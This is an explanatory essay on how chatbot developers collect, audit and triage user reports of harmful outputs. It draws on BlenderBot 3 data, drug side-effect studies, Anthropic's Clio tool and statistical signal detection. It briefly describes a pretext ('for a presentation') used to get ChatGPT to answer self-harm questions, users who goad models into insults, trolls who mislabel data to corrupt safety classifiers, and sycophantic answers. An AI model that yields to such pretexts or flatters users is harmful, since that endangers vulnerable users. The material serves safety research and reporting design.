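Developers may need the whole conversation to reproduce a failure, but they don't need permission to train on it. Asking for both together discourages reports from people with the most sensitive conversations, such as those about illness or self-harm, where a bad answer can do great damage. We don't know how many people this puts off. The privacy notice that Frik and colleagues tested changed few participants' feelings about giving feedback, but those participants were discussing shopping. In real products, the notice often appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and sometimes after the company had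 received the rating. A separate tick box for training would leave the developer with less training data and give the user one more decision, but that seems worthwhile to get more reports about sensitive subjects.

### Confirmation and replies

Some products gave no sign that a report had gone through. Frik and colleagues recommend filling in the thumb icon, showing a short thank-you message and giving users five to ten seconds to withdraw their feedback. They also recommend accepting only one form per output, because participants found it confusing when a second click seemed to undo the first.

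That last rule makes sense for ratings but works poorly for reports of harm, because people often learn only later, from a doctor or the consequences, that an answer was dangerous. A user who clicked thumbs-down on Monday because the answer was vague needs to be able to add on Wednesday that it was also wrong.

Some participants in the eBay study doubted that product teams would read their feedback. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, 17 had received any follow-up, and 15 of those were satisfied with it.

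The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the web form OpenAI directs users to under the EU's Digital Services Act, and described the results in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. In September 2025, researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. They reported the 20 most harmful answers separately. After two weeks they had received one reply, which didn't identify the report it was answering or offer any next step.

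This is a small test. The researchers sometimes told the chatbot their questions were "for a presentation" to get it to answer, so the answers don't all represent ordinary use. OpenAI may also have treated 20 reports from one account on one day as a single case, and it could have read them all without replying. Still, a real child in that position could not have known whether anyone had read her reports.

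OpenAI doesn't promise a reply to everyone. For complaints under the UK's Online Safety Act, it aims to finish its review within ten business days and follows up only if it needs more information or has some to share. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it will tell people, "as appropriate", whether it acted on their report.

The obvious defence for not replying personally to every report is cost. In a hypothetical example, if a large service received 10,000 reports a day and each reply took five minutes, replying would take about 830 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time staff. Frik and colleagues advise developers not to promise personal replies. A cheaper option is to group reports of the same failure and send everyone who reported it the same message when the fix is ready.

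Privacy protection makes even that harder, because a company that removes the user's identity from a report may no longer know whom to write to. Some of the eBay participants wanted the company to keep their user ID for this reason. A random report number would let the user look up the report's status without the reviewer learning who sent it.

### Individual ratings and collective feedback

All the choices so far assume that one person reports one answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu object to this, arguing that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage quick, frequent ratings of performance and discourage group feedback and discussion between users. Only people who use the chatbot can give feedback through it, and they do so alone and can't change it later. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's view, OpenAI began by asking for substantial accounts of risk and ended up collecting what fitted easily into its training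 process.

In May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, recruited through social media, user forums and a paid survey site. They asked the 152 who had written comments why, giving each motive one point when a respondent selected it and two more when it was the main one. "To contribute to AI development" scored 159 points. Expressing social or ethical concerns scored 32, the lowest of the five listed motives.

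The survey records what people did but can't show that the interface caused it. ChatGPT's comment form had a checkbox for harm at the time, and users may have encountered more bugs than harmful answers. The respondents were also early adopters, mostly men and mostly under 35. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general.

A developer could reply that one user's report is enough to flag a wrong medicine dose, and that reviewers can combine individual reports. Open discussion would expose private conversations, and users who want to discuss problems openly can do so elsewhere. About a fifth of the respondents had shared feedback on other platforms, most often on X. Developers have also tried public deliberation separately from user reporting. Anthropic, for example, has experimented with having members of the public help draft a constitution, a set of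 written principles for its model. Such deliberation is arguably a better way to decide what rules a model should follow, while reports show where the model breaks them.

This reply works for the wrong dose but not for bias. Suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience. Each user sees one reasonable-looking answer and has nothing to report. The pattern appears only when people compare answers, and a thumbs-down button doesn't help them do that. Developers could deal with part of the problem with little effort by letting a trade union, a patients' group or a school submit a set of examples as one report. Cooper and Zafiroglu want more than this, a continuing dialogue between companies and the public about what language models are for, which no report form can provide.

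### Paying for reports

Developers can offer prizes or bounties for work that hardly anyone would do for free, such as spending two days comparing a chatbot's salary advice across 200 invented job seekers. Payment may also attract people with skills that the developer lacks.

Paying users for reports changes who reports and what they look for. Suppose that in a normal month 40 users report wrong medicine doses and ten report insults. The developer then offers a bounty for each harmful output, and 20 hobbyists each coax 30 insults out of the model. The developer now has 610 reports of insults and 40 of wrong doses, although nothing has changed in ordinary use. If it ranked problems by the number of reports, it would mistakenly fix the insults first. A bounty that pays more for worse outputs changes reporting even more, turning it into adversarial testing.

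Contest rules can also bias feedback. OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest gave credit for new findings, which makes sense for discovering failures. But a developer also needs repeat reports of known failures to learn how common they are.

Developers can avoid most of this by keeping paid reports in a separate queue and never counting them as evidence of how often a problem occurs. They can also pay people for their time instead of their findings. Frik and colleagues gave each participant $50 for completing the interview. A developer could pay a few hundred carers or new parents to use a chatbot as they normally would for a month and note anything that worried them. Because the payment wouldn't depend on how many problems they found, it would give them no reason to provoke the model, although knowing that someone was studying them might still change how they behaved. Developers probably don't need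 to pay for ordinary reports, because many of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents wrote comments simply because they wanted to contribute.

### An example form for harmful outputs

The form below is an untested example. Users would open it from a menu item called "Report a harmful answer" under each of the chatbot's answers, or from a link in the thumbs-down form. Every question is optional.

| Field | Wording and choices | Justification |
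|---|---|---|
| Notice | "If someone is in danger now, contact the emergency services. We may not read this report for several days." | Some people will report in the middle of an emergency, and a review can take two weeks |
| Scope | "What are you reporting?" This answer / Several answers / The whole conversation | Users disagree about what a button refers to, and some harm builds up gradually |
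| Problem | "What was wrong? Choose all that apply." False or misleading / Left out an important warning / Encouraged something dangerous / Offensive or unfair / Sexual or disturbing / Possible legal or privacy problem / Failed to help in an emergency / Other | Eight reasons in plain words, including failures to say something |
| Severity | "Could this hurt someone?" It already has / It could / I'm not sure / No | A dangerous mistake doesn't end up among ordinary inaccuracies, and reviewers can start with actual injuries |
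| Explanation | "What happened, and how do you know there was a problem?" (large text box) | This is where the user can add facts from outside the conversation |
| Situation | "What were you doing?" Using the chatbot as I normally would / Trying it out / Testing whether it would fail | Reviewers can separate ordinary use from adversarial testing, though some people will answer untruthfully |
| Context | "What may our reviewers read?" Only my question and this answer / The whole conversation (this helps us most) | A user can report one answer without revealing everything else |
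| Training | "You may also use this to train your models." (box left empty) | Investigation doesn't require training, and the user may have opted out |
| Contact | "You may write to me about this report." (email address) | A reviewer may have questions, and some users want to know the result |
| Confirmation | "Thank you. Your report number is 48213. Use it to check progress, add information or withdraw the report." | The user knows that the report arrived and can add what they learn later |

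The software should automatically record the date and the versions of the model and system prompt, because a reviewer needs these details to reproduce the answer and users don't know them. OpenAI's support staff ask users who report technical faults to supply their browser version and device type by hand, which is a lot to expect of someone upset by a harmful output.

This form is longer than Frik and colleagues would advise for routine feedback, and some people will abandon it, though they can still rate the response with the thumbs. If testing showed that the length was a serious problem, the question about the user's situation would be the first to cut, because reviewers can often guess the answer from the conversation.

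A man with high blood pressure whose chatbot recommended a decongestant could complete the report form in about a minute. He would tick "Left out an important warning" and "It could", and write down what his pharmacist had told him. He might share only his question and the answer, because he had asked about his divorce earlier in the chat. The reviewer could still test other wordings of the question. If he left an email address, the company could tell him when the model began to give the warning.

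## How much harm user reports miss

Even a perfect form collects only the harms that people notice and choose to report. The man with high blood pressure reported the chatbot's advice about the decongestant because his pharmacist happened to catch the mistake. Someone who bought the same remedy at a supermarket would probably never have learned that the chatbot had left out a warning, so the developer would have received no report.

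### The steps between a harmful output and a report

A harmful output leads to a user report only if the user gets through four steps.

1. **The user notices the harm.** People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to spot a false one. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), which examines why people give chatbots little useful feedback, participants described passing on answers they had barely checked. One said, "I just copy and paste it without thinking about the feedback".
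2. **The user blames the model.** A person who feels dizzy after taking a cold remedy may blame the cold, the remedy or a bad night's sleep.
3. **The user finds the channel.** As Frik and colleagues found, some people with a serious complaint pass over the thumbs icons at first.
4. **The user bothers to use it.** When a chat goes wrong, the easiest thing to do is close it, and participants in *Feedback by Design* did abandon chats that had drifted away from what they wanted.

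The losses multiply:

**expected reports = harmful outputs × P(notices) × P(blames the model) × P(finds the channel) × P(bothers)**

Each probability applies only to the people who got through the step before. The figures below are invented.

| | 1,000 wrong medicine doses | 1,000 insults |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 10% | 100% |
| Blames the model | 50% | 90% |
| Finds the channel | 60% | 60% |
| Bothers | 30% | 30% |
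| Reports | 9 | 162 |

The developer receives 18 times as many reports of insults as of wrong doses, although the two failures are equally common and both groups of users have the same form. Better design can't close this gap, because it affects only the last two steps, finding the form and filling it in. If every user who blamed the model did both, the developer would still get only 50 reports of wrong doses.

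### A worked example: BlenderBot 3

Measuring these losses requires counting the harmful outputs that nobody reported. Meta made this possible for BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, by publishing the conversations of users who agreed to share them, along with their feedback. The system predates ChatGPT, made small talk more than it did useful work, and was far weaker than current models, but developers have rarely released similar data.

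In *BlenderBot 3*, published when the chatbot of that name launched, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) warned that members of the public might not care enough to give adequate feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations with the chatbot from 5 August to 17 November 2022. Users could rate any of its messages and could choose "inappropriate" as a reason for a thumbs-down. The researchers also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages, including many that users had not rated. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided.

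The share of inappropriate messages that users caught follows from three figures:

1. The crowdworkers judged about 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate. Across all 2,762,243 messages, that comes to about 30,400.
2. Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate. The crowdworkers judged 45.8% of these to be good, which leaves about 1,230.
3. Dividing 1,230 by 30,400 gives about 4%.

So for every inappropriate message that users flagged as such, they let about 24 others pass.

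The 4% is a rough figure. It could be too high, because the crowdworkers may have judged some of the 1,230 messages bad for another reason, such as making no sense. It could also be too low. The published tables disagree slightly about the number of flags, and the higher count, about 2,780, would give 5%. Crowdworkers also make mistakes, which matter a lot when inappropriate messages are rare. If they wrongly marked just one harmless message in 200 as inappropriate, the true number of inappropriate messages would be nearer 16,600, and users would have caught about 7%. The 1.1% seems to rest on only about 70 inappropriate messages in a sample of some 6,200.

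Users may also have chosen a different reason, for instance "nonsensical" for a message that was both nonsensical and offensive. If the bad messages they flagged for other reasons were inappropriate as often as bad messages in general, then users gave a thumbs-down of some kind to about 10% of inappropriate messages. Each of these corrections, taken alone, still leaves about nine in ten inappropriate messages unreported.

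Inappropriate messages should also be among the easier failures to report. A user who reads an insult knows at once that something is wrong and who is responsible, so most of the unreported cases were probably lost at the last two steps. The share reported would presumably be even lower for a wrong medicine dose, because most of those cases are lost at the first two steps.

### How much of the harm arose in ordinary use

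Xu and colleagues used BlenderBot's safety filter to divide the conversations into adversarial and standard ones. They called a conversation adversarial if the filter had marked more than 5% of its messages as unsafe.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Messages from the chatbot | 1,962,639 | 799,604 |
| Share that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
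| Estimated number of inappropriate messages | 11,600 | 19,200 |
| Share of all inappropriate messages | 38% | 62% |

A message in an adversarial conversation was four times as likely to be inappropriate as one in a standard conversation, but standard conversations were so much more common that they still produced over a third of all inappropriate messages.

That share depends heavily on the cut-off, which Xu and colleagues describe as relatively arbitrary. With a cut-off of 2% the standard share falls to about 12%, and with 1% to about 9%. These lower cut-offs are probably too strict, since the average conversation had about 23 messages. At 2%, a single marked message makes any conversation of fewer than 50 messages adversarial, even if the user only swore once. At 5%, some conversations with real provocation must have been counted as standard. The mix also depends on publicity. In a small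 trial before the launch, with users recruited through advertising, hostile conversations were much less common than after the press had covered the chatbot. A cautious estimate is that ordinary use produced between a tenth and two fifths of BlenderBot's inappropriate messages.

The same tables suggest that the unreported messages were not a random sample. Users flagged about 9% of the inappropriate messages in standard conversations but only about 2% in adversarial ones, presumably because someone who has been goading a chatbot is pleased when it gives way. As a result, standard conversations produced about 72% of the flags that crowdworkers agreed with, though they contained only 38% of the inappropriate messages. This bias helps a developer who wants to learn about ordinary use, but anyone who treated the flags as representative of all the harm would badly underestimate the effect of provocation.

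### How often people rate newer systems

BlenderBot's users were unusually willing to help. A banner told them throughout that the model had faults and that their feedback could improve it. They rated about 4.5% of its messages, and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating.

Published feedback rates for newer chatbots are scarce, but one comes from a coding assistant that Google built for its own engineers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined about 6,300 conversations that 372 regular users had with it between March and May 2025. The engineers rated about 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Even though the product was their employer's, they didn't think rating it was worth interrupting their work. The figure covers ratings of every kind, so the rate for reports of harm must be lower.

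Nam and colleagues tried to recover some of the missing feedback from what the engineers typed next. They had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message, and it found approval or annoyance in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a rating. Human checkers agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of messages the model had classed as negative. This is an easy way around the last two steps, since an annoyed user doesn't have to find a button or decide to click it. It doesn't help with the first two steps, because, as the researchers point out, a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

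*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on ratings of Anthropic's Claude, cautions that users who give ratings are self-selected and are probably more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly. A thumbs-up also doesn't rule out harm, since users tended to approve of conversations that risked weakening their own judgement.

### Drug side effects

Medicine has the best-studied version of this problem. After a drug goes on sale, regulators rely largely on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects voluntarily. Researchers can estimate what these reports miss by closely monitoring a group of patients, counting their side effects, and checking how many were reported.

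*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, covered 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure was between 82% and 98%. Most serious side effects went unreported too. In general practice, the median was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an extreme case in which Canadian hospitals had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme.

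These estimates are old, and later work has not produced firmer ones. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still relies on a figure from 2006 and describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown. More recent reviews have examined why people don't report. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies and found little change since their 2009 review. Several of the reasons closely match the steps a chatbot user has to get through to report harm.

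| Step | Reason that health professionals gave | Studies that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | They didn't recognise the side effect, or didn't know what they should report | 86% |
| Blames the drug | They thought it nearly impossible to be certain that the drug was responsible | 34% |
| Finds the channel | They had no form to hand | 34% |
| Bothers | They lacked the time or interest, or put it off | 85% |

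The percentages count studies, so they don't show how many cases each step loses.

Patients' own reports more closely resemble chatbot feedback, though researchers have studied them less. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 usable studies. Three linked reporting to education, all finding that more educated patients were more likely to report. Single studies found the same for patients with higher incomes and for those living in towns. If chatbot users behave similarly, developers hear less from less educated, poorer and rural users, who may also find it harder to check an answer elsewhere.

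The comparison is imperfect because reporting a side effect takes much longer than clicking a thumbs-down, which should make chatbot users more likely to report. But the professionals in these studies had medical training and a patient in front of them, and most side effects still went unreported. There is little reason to expect a higher reporting rate from members of the public who ask a chatbot one question and close the window.

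### Why fewer reports need not mean less harm

The number of reports is the amount of harm multiplied by the share that people report, so a drop in reports may come from a change in either. The developer may have fixed the model, but it may also have moved the report button into a menu, or users may have stopped reporting because nobody replied. A more capable model can also get fewer reports because its mistakes are harder to notice. Users are less likely to suspect a fluent, well-organised answer with one wrong number than a clumsy one.

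*Pharmacovigilance-based 12-year post-marketing safety analysis of quadrivalent influenza vaccines in children* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that American reports of side effects from children's flu vaccines fell by as much as 66.5% during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of children who had the vaccine fell only about 13% in relative terms, from 63.7% in 2019–20 to 55.4% four years later. Fu, Huang and colleagues concluded that people were probably reporting less, perhaps because they saw doctors less often and health services were overstretched. This is an inference, because they had no direct count of side effects, but it is more likely than the vaccine suddenly becoming much safer.

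Publicity can increase the number of reports. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of an antidepressant. Reports of side effects averaged six a month until the press took up the story. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that reports averaged 79 a month while television news was covering patients' complaints, then fell back to about their earlier level, although the drug stayed the same throughout. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. A chatbot developer that released a fix just as news coverage faded could easily credit the fix with a fall in reports that would have happened anyway.

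Changes to the reporting channel also have a large effect on the number of reports. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) pooled five trials in which health professionals who received training, a reminder card and a report form sent about three times as many reports as those who did not, though the reviewers rate the evidence as low in certainty. A developer that improves its form should therefore expect more reports even if the model has not got worse.

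Meta's comparison of BlenderBot with a retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, is a small example of user reports and harm moving in different directions. Crowdworkers judged 4.6% of the old version's answers nonsensical and 2.5% of the new version's, but users flagged 0.38% of the old version's messages as nonsensical and 0.52% of the new version's. For inappropriate messages, both measures fell by at least half. The user figures come from only 957 conversations, so the disagreement may be due to chance. Without the crowdworkers' ratings, however, Meta could not have known which of the two changes in user flags to believe.

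### Random audits

The remedy is for developers to regularly run the kind of random audit that Meta did once, in which reviewers check randomly chosen conversations for harmful outputs. Because the sample doesn't depend on what users noticed or reported, the developer can estimate the amount of harm and the share that reports catch.

Take an invented service with two million conversations a month, where reviewers audit 10,000 of them each time.

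| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed user reports | 400 | 200 |
| Harmful conversations in the audit | 50 | 52 |
| Estimated harmful conversations in the month | 10,000 | 10,400 |
| Share that users reported | 4% | 1.9% |

The audit suggests that harm stayed about the same while users became half as likely to report it. From reports alone, the developer would have concluded that harm had halved. The 95% confidence interval for March is roughly 7,200 to 12,800 harmful conversations, so an audit of this size would miss a small improvement. But if harm had halved, the April audit should have found about 25 cases, and the 52 it found would be very unlikely.

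A developer can get a better estimate from the same effort by sampling reported and unreported conversations at different rates. Meta's crowdworkers checked all 2,272 messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, but only 6,207 of the 2.6 million without feedback. Each checked message in the second group therefore stood for about 425 others. To estimate the total number of harmful messages, the developer multiplies the estimated harmful share of each group by the group's size and adds the results.

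Random audits, like replay, are poor at detecting rare failures. If reviewers find no cases of a given failure in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit after zero cases in *n* conversations is about 3/*n*). In the invented service, that could mean up to 600 cases a month, so here too the developer has to oversample risky conversations.

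Reviewers also have to be able to recognise the harm. A crowdworker can spot an insult but may miss a wrong dose, so conversations about medicines need a pharmacist to review them. Even a pharmacist can't see what the user left out of the conversation. The medical studies measured harm more accurately by following the patients themselves. A developer could similarly ask a random sample of users, a week after they asked about their health, whether they had followed the answer and what had happened. Many would decline, and those who replied would not be typical. But the survey would reach some people who had never connected what happened to them with the chatbot's advice.

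## Sorting reports and confirming the failures

Reports reach a developer unsorted. A warning about a dangerous answer may arrive between a complaint about a slow page and a joke, and five people may describe the same failure in five different ways. Triage turns these reports into a list of confirmed failures, each with someone responsible for fixing it. Anthropic and the drug regulators have published parts of their processes for handling such reports, but the full sequence below is a proposal.

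In a hypothetical example, a chatbot tells some parents that a spoonful of honey will ease a six-month-old's cough. Honey is a common remedy for older children, but it can cause botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning, in babies under one. Four people report the answer.

### From a report to a confirmed failure

1. **Remove personal data.** Software masks names, addresses and account numbers before a reviewer opens the report, and stores any contact details separately under the report number. The developer has to choose how much to mask. Too little masking eventually causes a leak. Too much destroys the evidence: if the software masks the baby's age, the report looks like a complaint about sound advice for a five-year-old, and the reviewer closes it.
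2. **Send emergencies to a person at once.** A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, looks for signs that someone is in danger now, such as "she has stopped feeding". It should raise the alarm on weak evidence, because a false alarm costs a trained employee only a few minutes. That employee needs permission to look up the stored contact details. If the classifier misses an emergency, the company may learn of an injury from a lawyer or a newspaper and then find the report in its own queue.
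3. **Group duplicates.** If one parent sends the same report twice, the developer should count it once. If four parents meet the same failure, it should put their reports together and count all four. Filing them under "home remedies" would bury them among harmless complaints, while leaving them apart would give four reviewers one apparent oddity each.
4. **Reproduce the output.** The reviewer restores the model version, system prompt and earlier messages, then asks the question many times. A reviewer who tests a newer version by mistake may conclude that the user was wrong, and the failure may then return in a later version.
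5. **Rate severity and reach.** A paediatrician judges how badly the advice could hurt a baby, and an analyst estimates how many conversations raise the question. If the developer uses the number of reports as a measure of reach, it will neglect failures that users seldom notice.
6. **Decide whether the output broke the developer's rules.** If it did, the model needs correcting. If it was harmful but allowed, the rules need correcting, and the report should go to the people who write them. Reviewers should rate the harm before they consult the rules, or they will tend to treat anything allowed as harmless. The sign of this mistake is a series of reports on one subject, all closed as "no violation".
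7. **Assign an owner.** One named person gets the failure, a deadline and the authority to change whatever caused it. Without an owner, a confirmed failure can still be there two versions later because each team thought another was dealing with it.

Duplicates also affect drug safety reporting. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues warn in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that repeated reports of one case can exaggerate a problem or hide another. They say there is no agreed best method of detecting duplicates and that any automatic cleaning will probably miss some, so someone should also look for them when reading individual cases.

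Reproducing the output can take many attempts because a model's answers vary. The saved conversation already proves that the model gave the dangerous answer once, so the reviewer repeats the question to estimate how often it does so. If the failure probability is *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all come out harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs 5% of the time, a single attempt misses it 95% of the time, 20 attempts miss it 36% of the time, and 60 attempts miss it about 5% of the time. A 1% failure takes about 300 attempts to reach the same 5% chance of missing it. "Could not reproduce" therefore means little after three tries, and the reviewer should record the number of attempts and keep the report so that it can be grouped with any similar ones that arrive later.

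Suppose four reports lead the developer to test the model, which recommends honey in 12 of 60 attempts, and a search of production traffic finds 500 conversations a day about coughs in babies under one. The best estimate is 100 dangerous answers a day (95% interval roughly 60 to 160), or about 3,000 a month.

### Careless and malicious reports

Some reports are false, since bored users may mark good answers as harmful and hostile users may mark harmful answers as good. Reproducing the output is a strong defence against invented failures, because the reviewer can see what the model does. But no company can reproduce the outputs behind millions of ratings, and if developers use those ratings as labels to train a safety classifier, false ones can do damage that nobody notices at the time.

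Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They built a benchmark called SafetyMix from 30,000 short messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled safe or unsafe. Half the messages were ordinary, and half were deliberately hard to judge, for instance because they were offensive without containing a swear word. They assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and made half the users "trolls" who gave bad labels. They then trained a classifier on all the users' labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

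They tried several ways of removing the bad labels. The most successful combined a check on users with a check on single messages:

1. Split the messages into several parts. Train a classifier on all but one part and have it predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat until every message has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each user, calculate the share of labels that disagree with the predictions. If the share is above a set threshold, discard everything from that user.
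3. Among the remaining users, discard each message whose label disagrees with its prediction.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

| Type of troll | Messages | Labels | Error without filtering | Error after removing suspect users and messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 80% reversed | 31% | 12% |
| Master | Hard to judge | 80% reversed | 29% | 11% |
| Lazy | Ordinary | 80% random | 16% | 8% |
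| Safe | Ordinary and hard | All marked safe | 21% | 10% |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and hard | All marked unsafe | 22% | 10% |
| Gaslight | Disguised unsafe text only | All marked safe | 21% | 28% |

Against standard trolls, removing only suspect messages left an error of 19%, and removing only suspect users left 23%. Doing both lowered it to 12%, fairly close to the 8% that the researchers reached when they knew exactly which of the trolls' data was bad and removed it. One odd label may be an honest mistake, but eight odd labels out of ten suggest a habit. However, removing a user who lies only some of the time also discards that user's good labels.

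The filter did worse than ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and no other method beat ordinary training. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised unsafe text. They consider this kind of troll realistic. On a chatbot, such a troll would give a thumbs-up to subtly dangerous answers and rate nothing else.

These experiments are small and old. Each used 200 training messages and a classifier with 128 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and the trolls followed simple rules. The researchers also tried a softer version on 527 real messages sent to BlenderBot 3. It scored each message on both its own content and the average of the same user's other messages, and it detected bad messages better than a score based on the message alone. So considering all of a user's messages seems sound, even if the exact figures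 won't carry over to a current system.

The rule has a serious flaw when applied to reports of harm, because it treats disagreement with a model as evidence of bad faith. A paediatric nurse who reports ten wrong answers about babies, all of which the classifier labels as fine, would look exactly like a troll. Her reports are the most valuable ones in the queue, since she can recognise errors that the model can't detect. The rule also can't assess someone who reports only once. It discards many good messages too, since only 54% of those it removed when tested against standard trolls should have been removed. A developer with plenty of training data can accept that loss, but not the loss of the one report about honey. It would be safer to use a troll score only to decide which reports to leave out of the counts and which accounts to check by hand, and never to delete a report.

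### Grouping conversations without reading them

A developer that wants to know how far a failure extends has to look beyond the reports to ordinary conversations, which contain people's illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in them without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
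2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without personal details.
5. A further check removes any summary that still contains private information.

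In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of Clio's summaries of individual conversations and none of its group summaries. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time. They estimated that running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

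Clio can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. It found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated network and removed it. Clio also helped Anthropic check its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where that rating and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

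The privacy measures also limit what the analyst can find out. An analyst might see a group called "advise parents on infant illnesses" with 3,000 conversations in it, but be unable to tell that some of the answers recommend honey. If the honey conversations formed their own group but it was too small, Clio would drop it or, in more recent use, might merge it with another. Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

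Nor can the analyst easily check whether a title is fair. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that three outside research groups had used the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations underneath. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds several warnings:

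- The instructions for writing titles favour clear descriptions of harm, so the titles sometimes "assume the worst". Simply agreeing with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy".
- If the question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none.
- Each conversation goes into one group only, although about 10% of them cover several topics.
- Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so the size of a group is a poor measure of how common something is.

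Anthropic recommends questions with fixed answers for measuring how common a behaviour is. User reports complement Clio here by suggesting which questions to ask. A developer is unlikely to think of asking "Does the assistant recommend honey for a child under one?" until a parent reports it. A model can then answer that question for each conversation in a large sample and count the results.

When Anthropic is looking for people who break its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts and read flagged conversations. It doesn't punish anyone based only on the group their conversations were sorted into. Even with the privacy protections in place, the system may be less private than it looks. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries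 and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that planted chats can defeat layered protections of this kind, and they doubt that anything short of formal privacy guarantees will be enough.

### Detecting a new problem after an update

Triage deals with failures one at a time, but a developer also wants to know whether an update has caused a new problem. The first sign may be a small change in what people complain about. Drug regulators have long faced the same task, and one tool they use is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the same share for all other drugs. A chatbot developer can similarly compare the share of reports about a type of failure before and after an update.

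In this invented example, the developer counts reports that the chatbot encouraged a delusion, such as a user's belief that the neighbours are sending coded messages through the television.

| | Encouraged delusions | Everything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the update | *A* = 90 | *B* = 17,910 | 18,000 |
| Before the update | *C* = 40 | *D* = 19,960 | 20,000 |

The ratio is

**PRR = [A/(A + B)] ÷ [C/(C + D)] = 0.5% ÷ 0.2% = 2.5**

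So the share of reports about delusions is two and a half times what it was. With counts this small, some of the difference could be luck. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the use of statistical signal detection methods* (2006), a consultation draft, calculates the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale:

**s = √(1/A + 1/C − 1/(A + B) − 1/(C + D)) ≈ 0.19**

The 95% interval runs from 2.5 ÷ e^(1.96*s*) to 2.5 × e^(1.96*s*), or about 1.7 to 3.6. Under one of the agency's rules, a result deserves attention if the lower end of the interval is at least 1 and there are at least three cases. The example easily meets this rule. The MHRA, which regulates medicines in Britain, says it previously used this ratio and now uses a related measure that adjusts for small counts.

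The ratio of 2.5 compares shares of reports, so it does not show that the new model encourages delusions two and a half times as often. The table does not include the number of conversations or unreported bad answers. Suppose the update also made the chatbot faster, so that complaints about slowness disappeared. If 40 people reported encouraged delusions in each period but total reports fell from 20,000 to 8,000, the ratio would still be 2.5.

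A surge in unrelated complaints can also hide a real signal. If a fault in image uploads brought in 27,000 extra complaints after the update, the 90 reports would make up 0.2% of 45,000, and the ratio would be 1. Drug-safety researchers call this masking, and it is one reason Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a signal as proof of safety.

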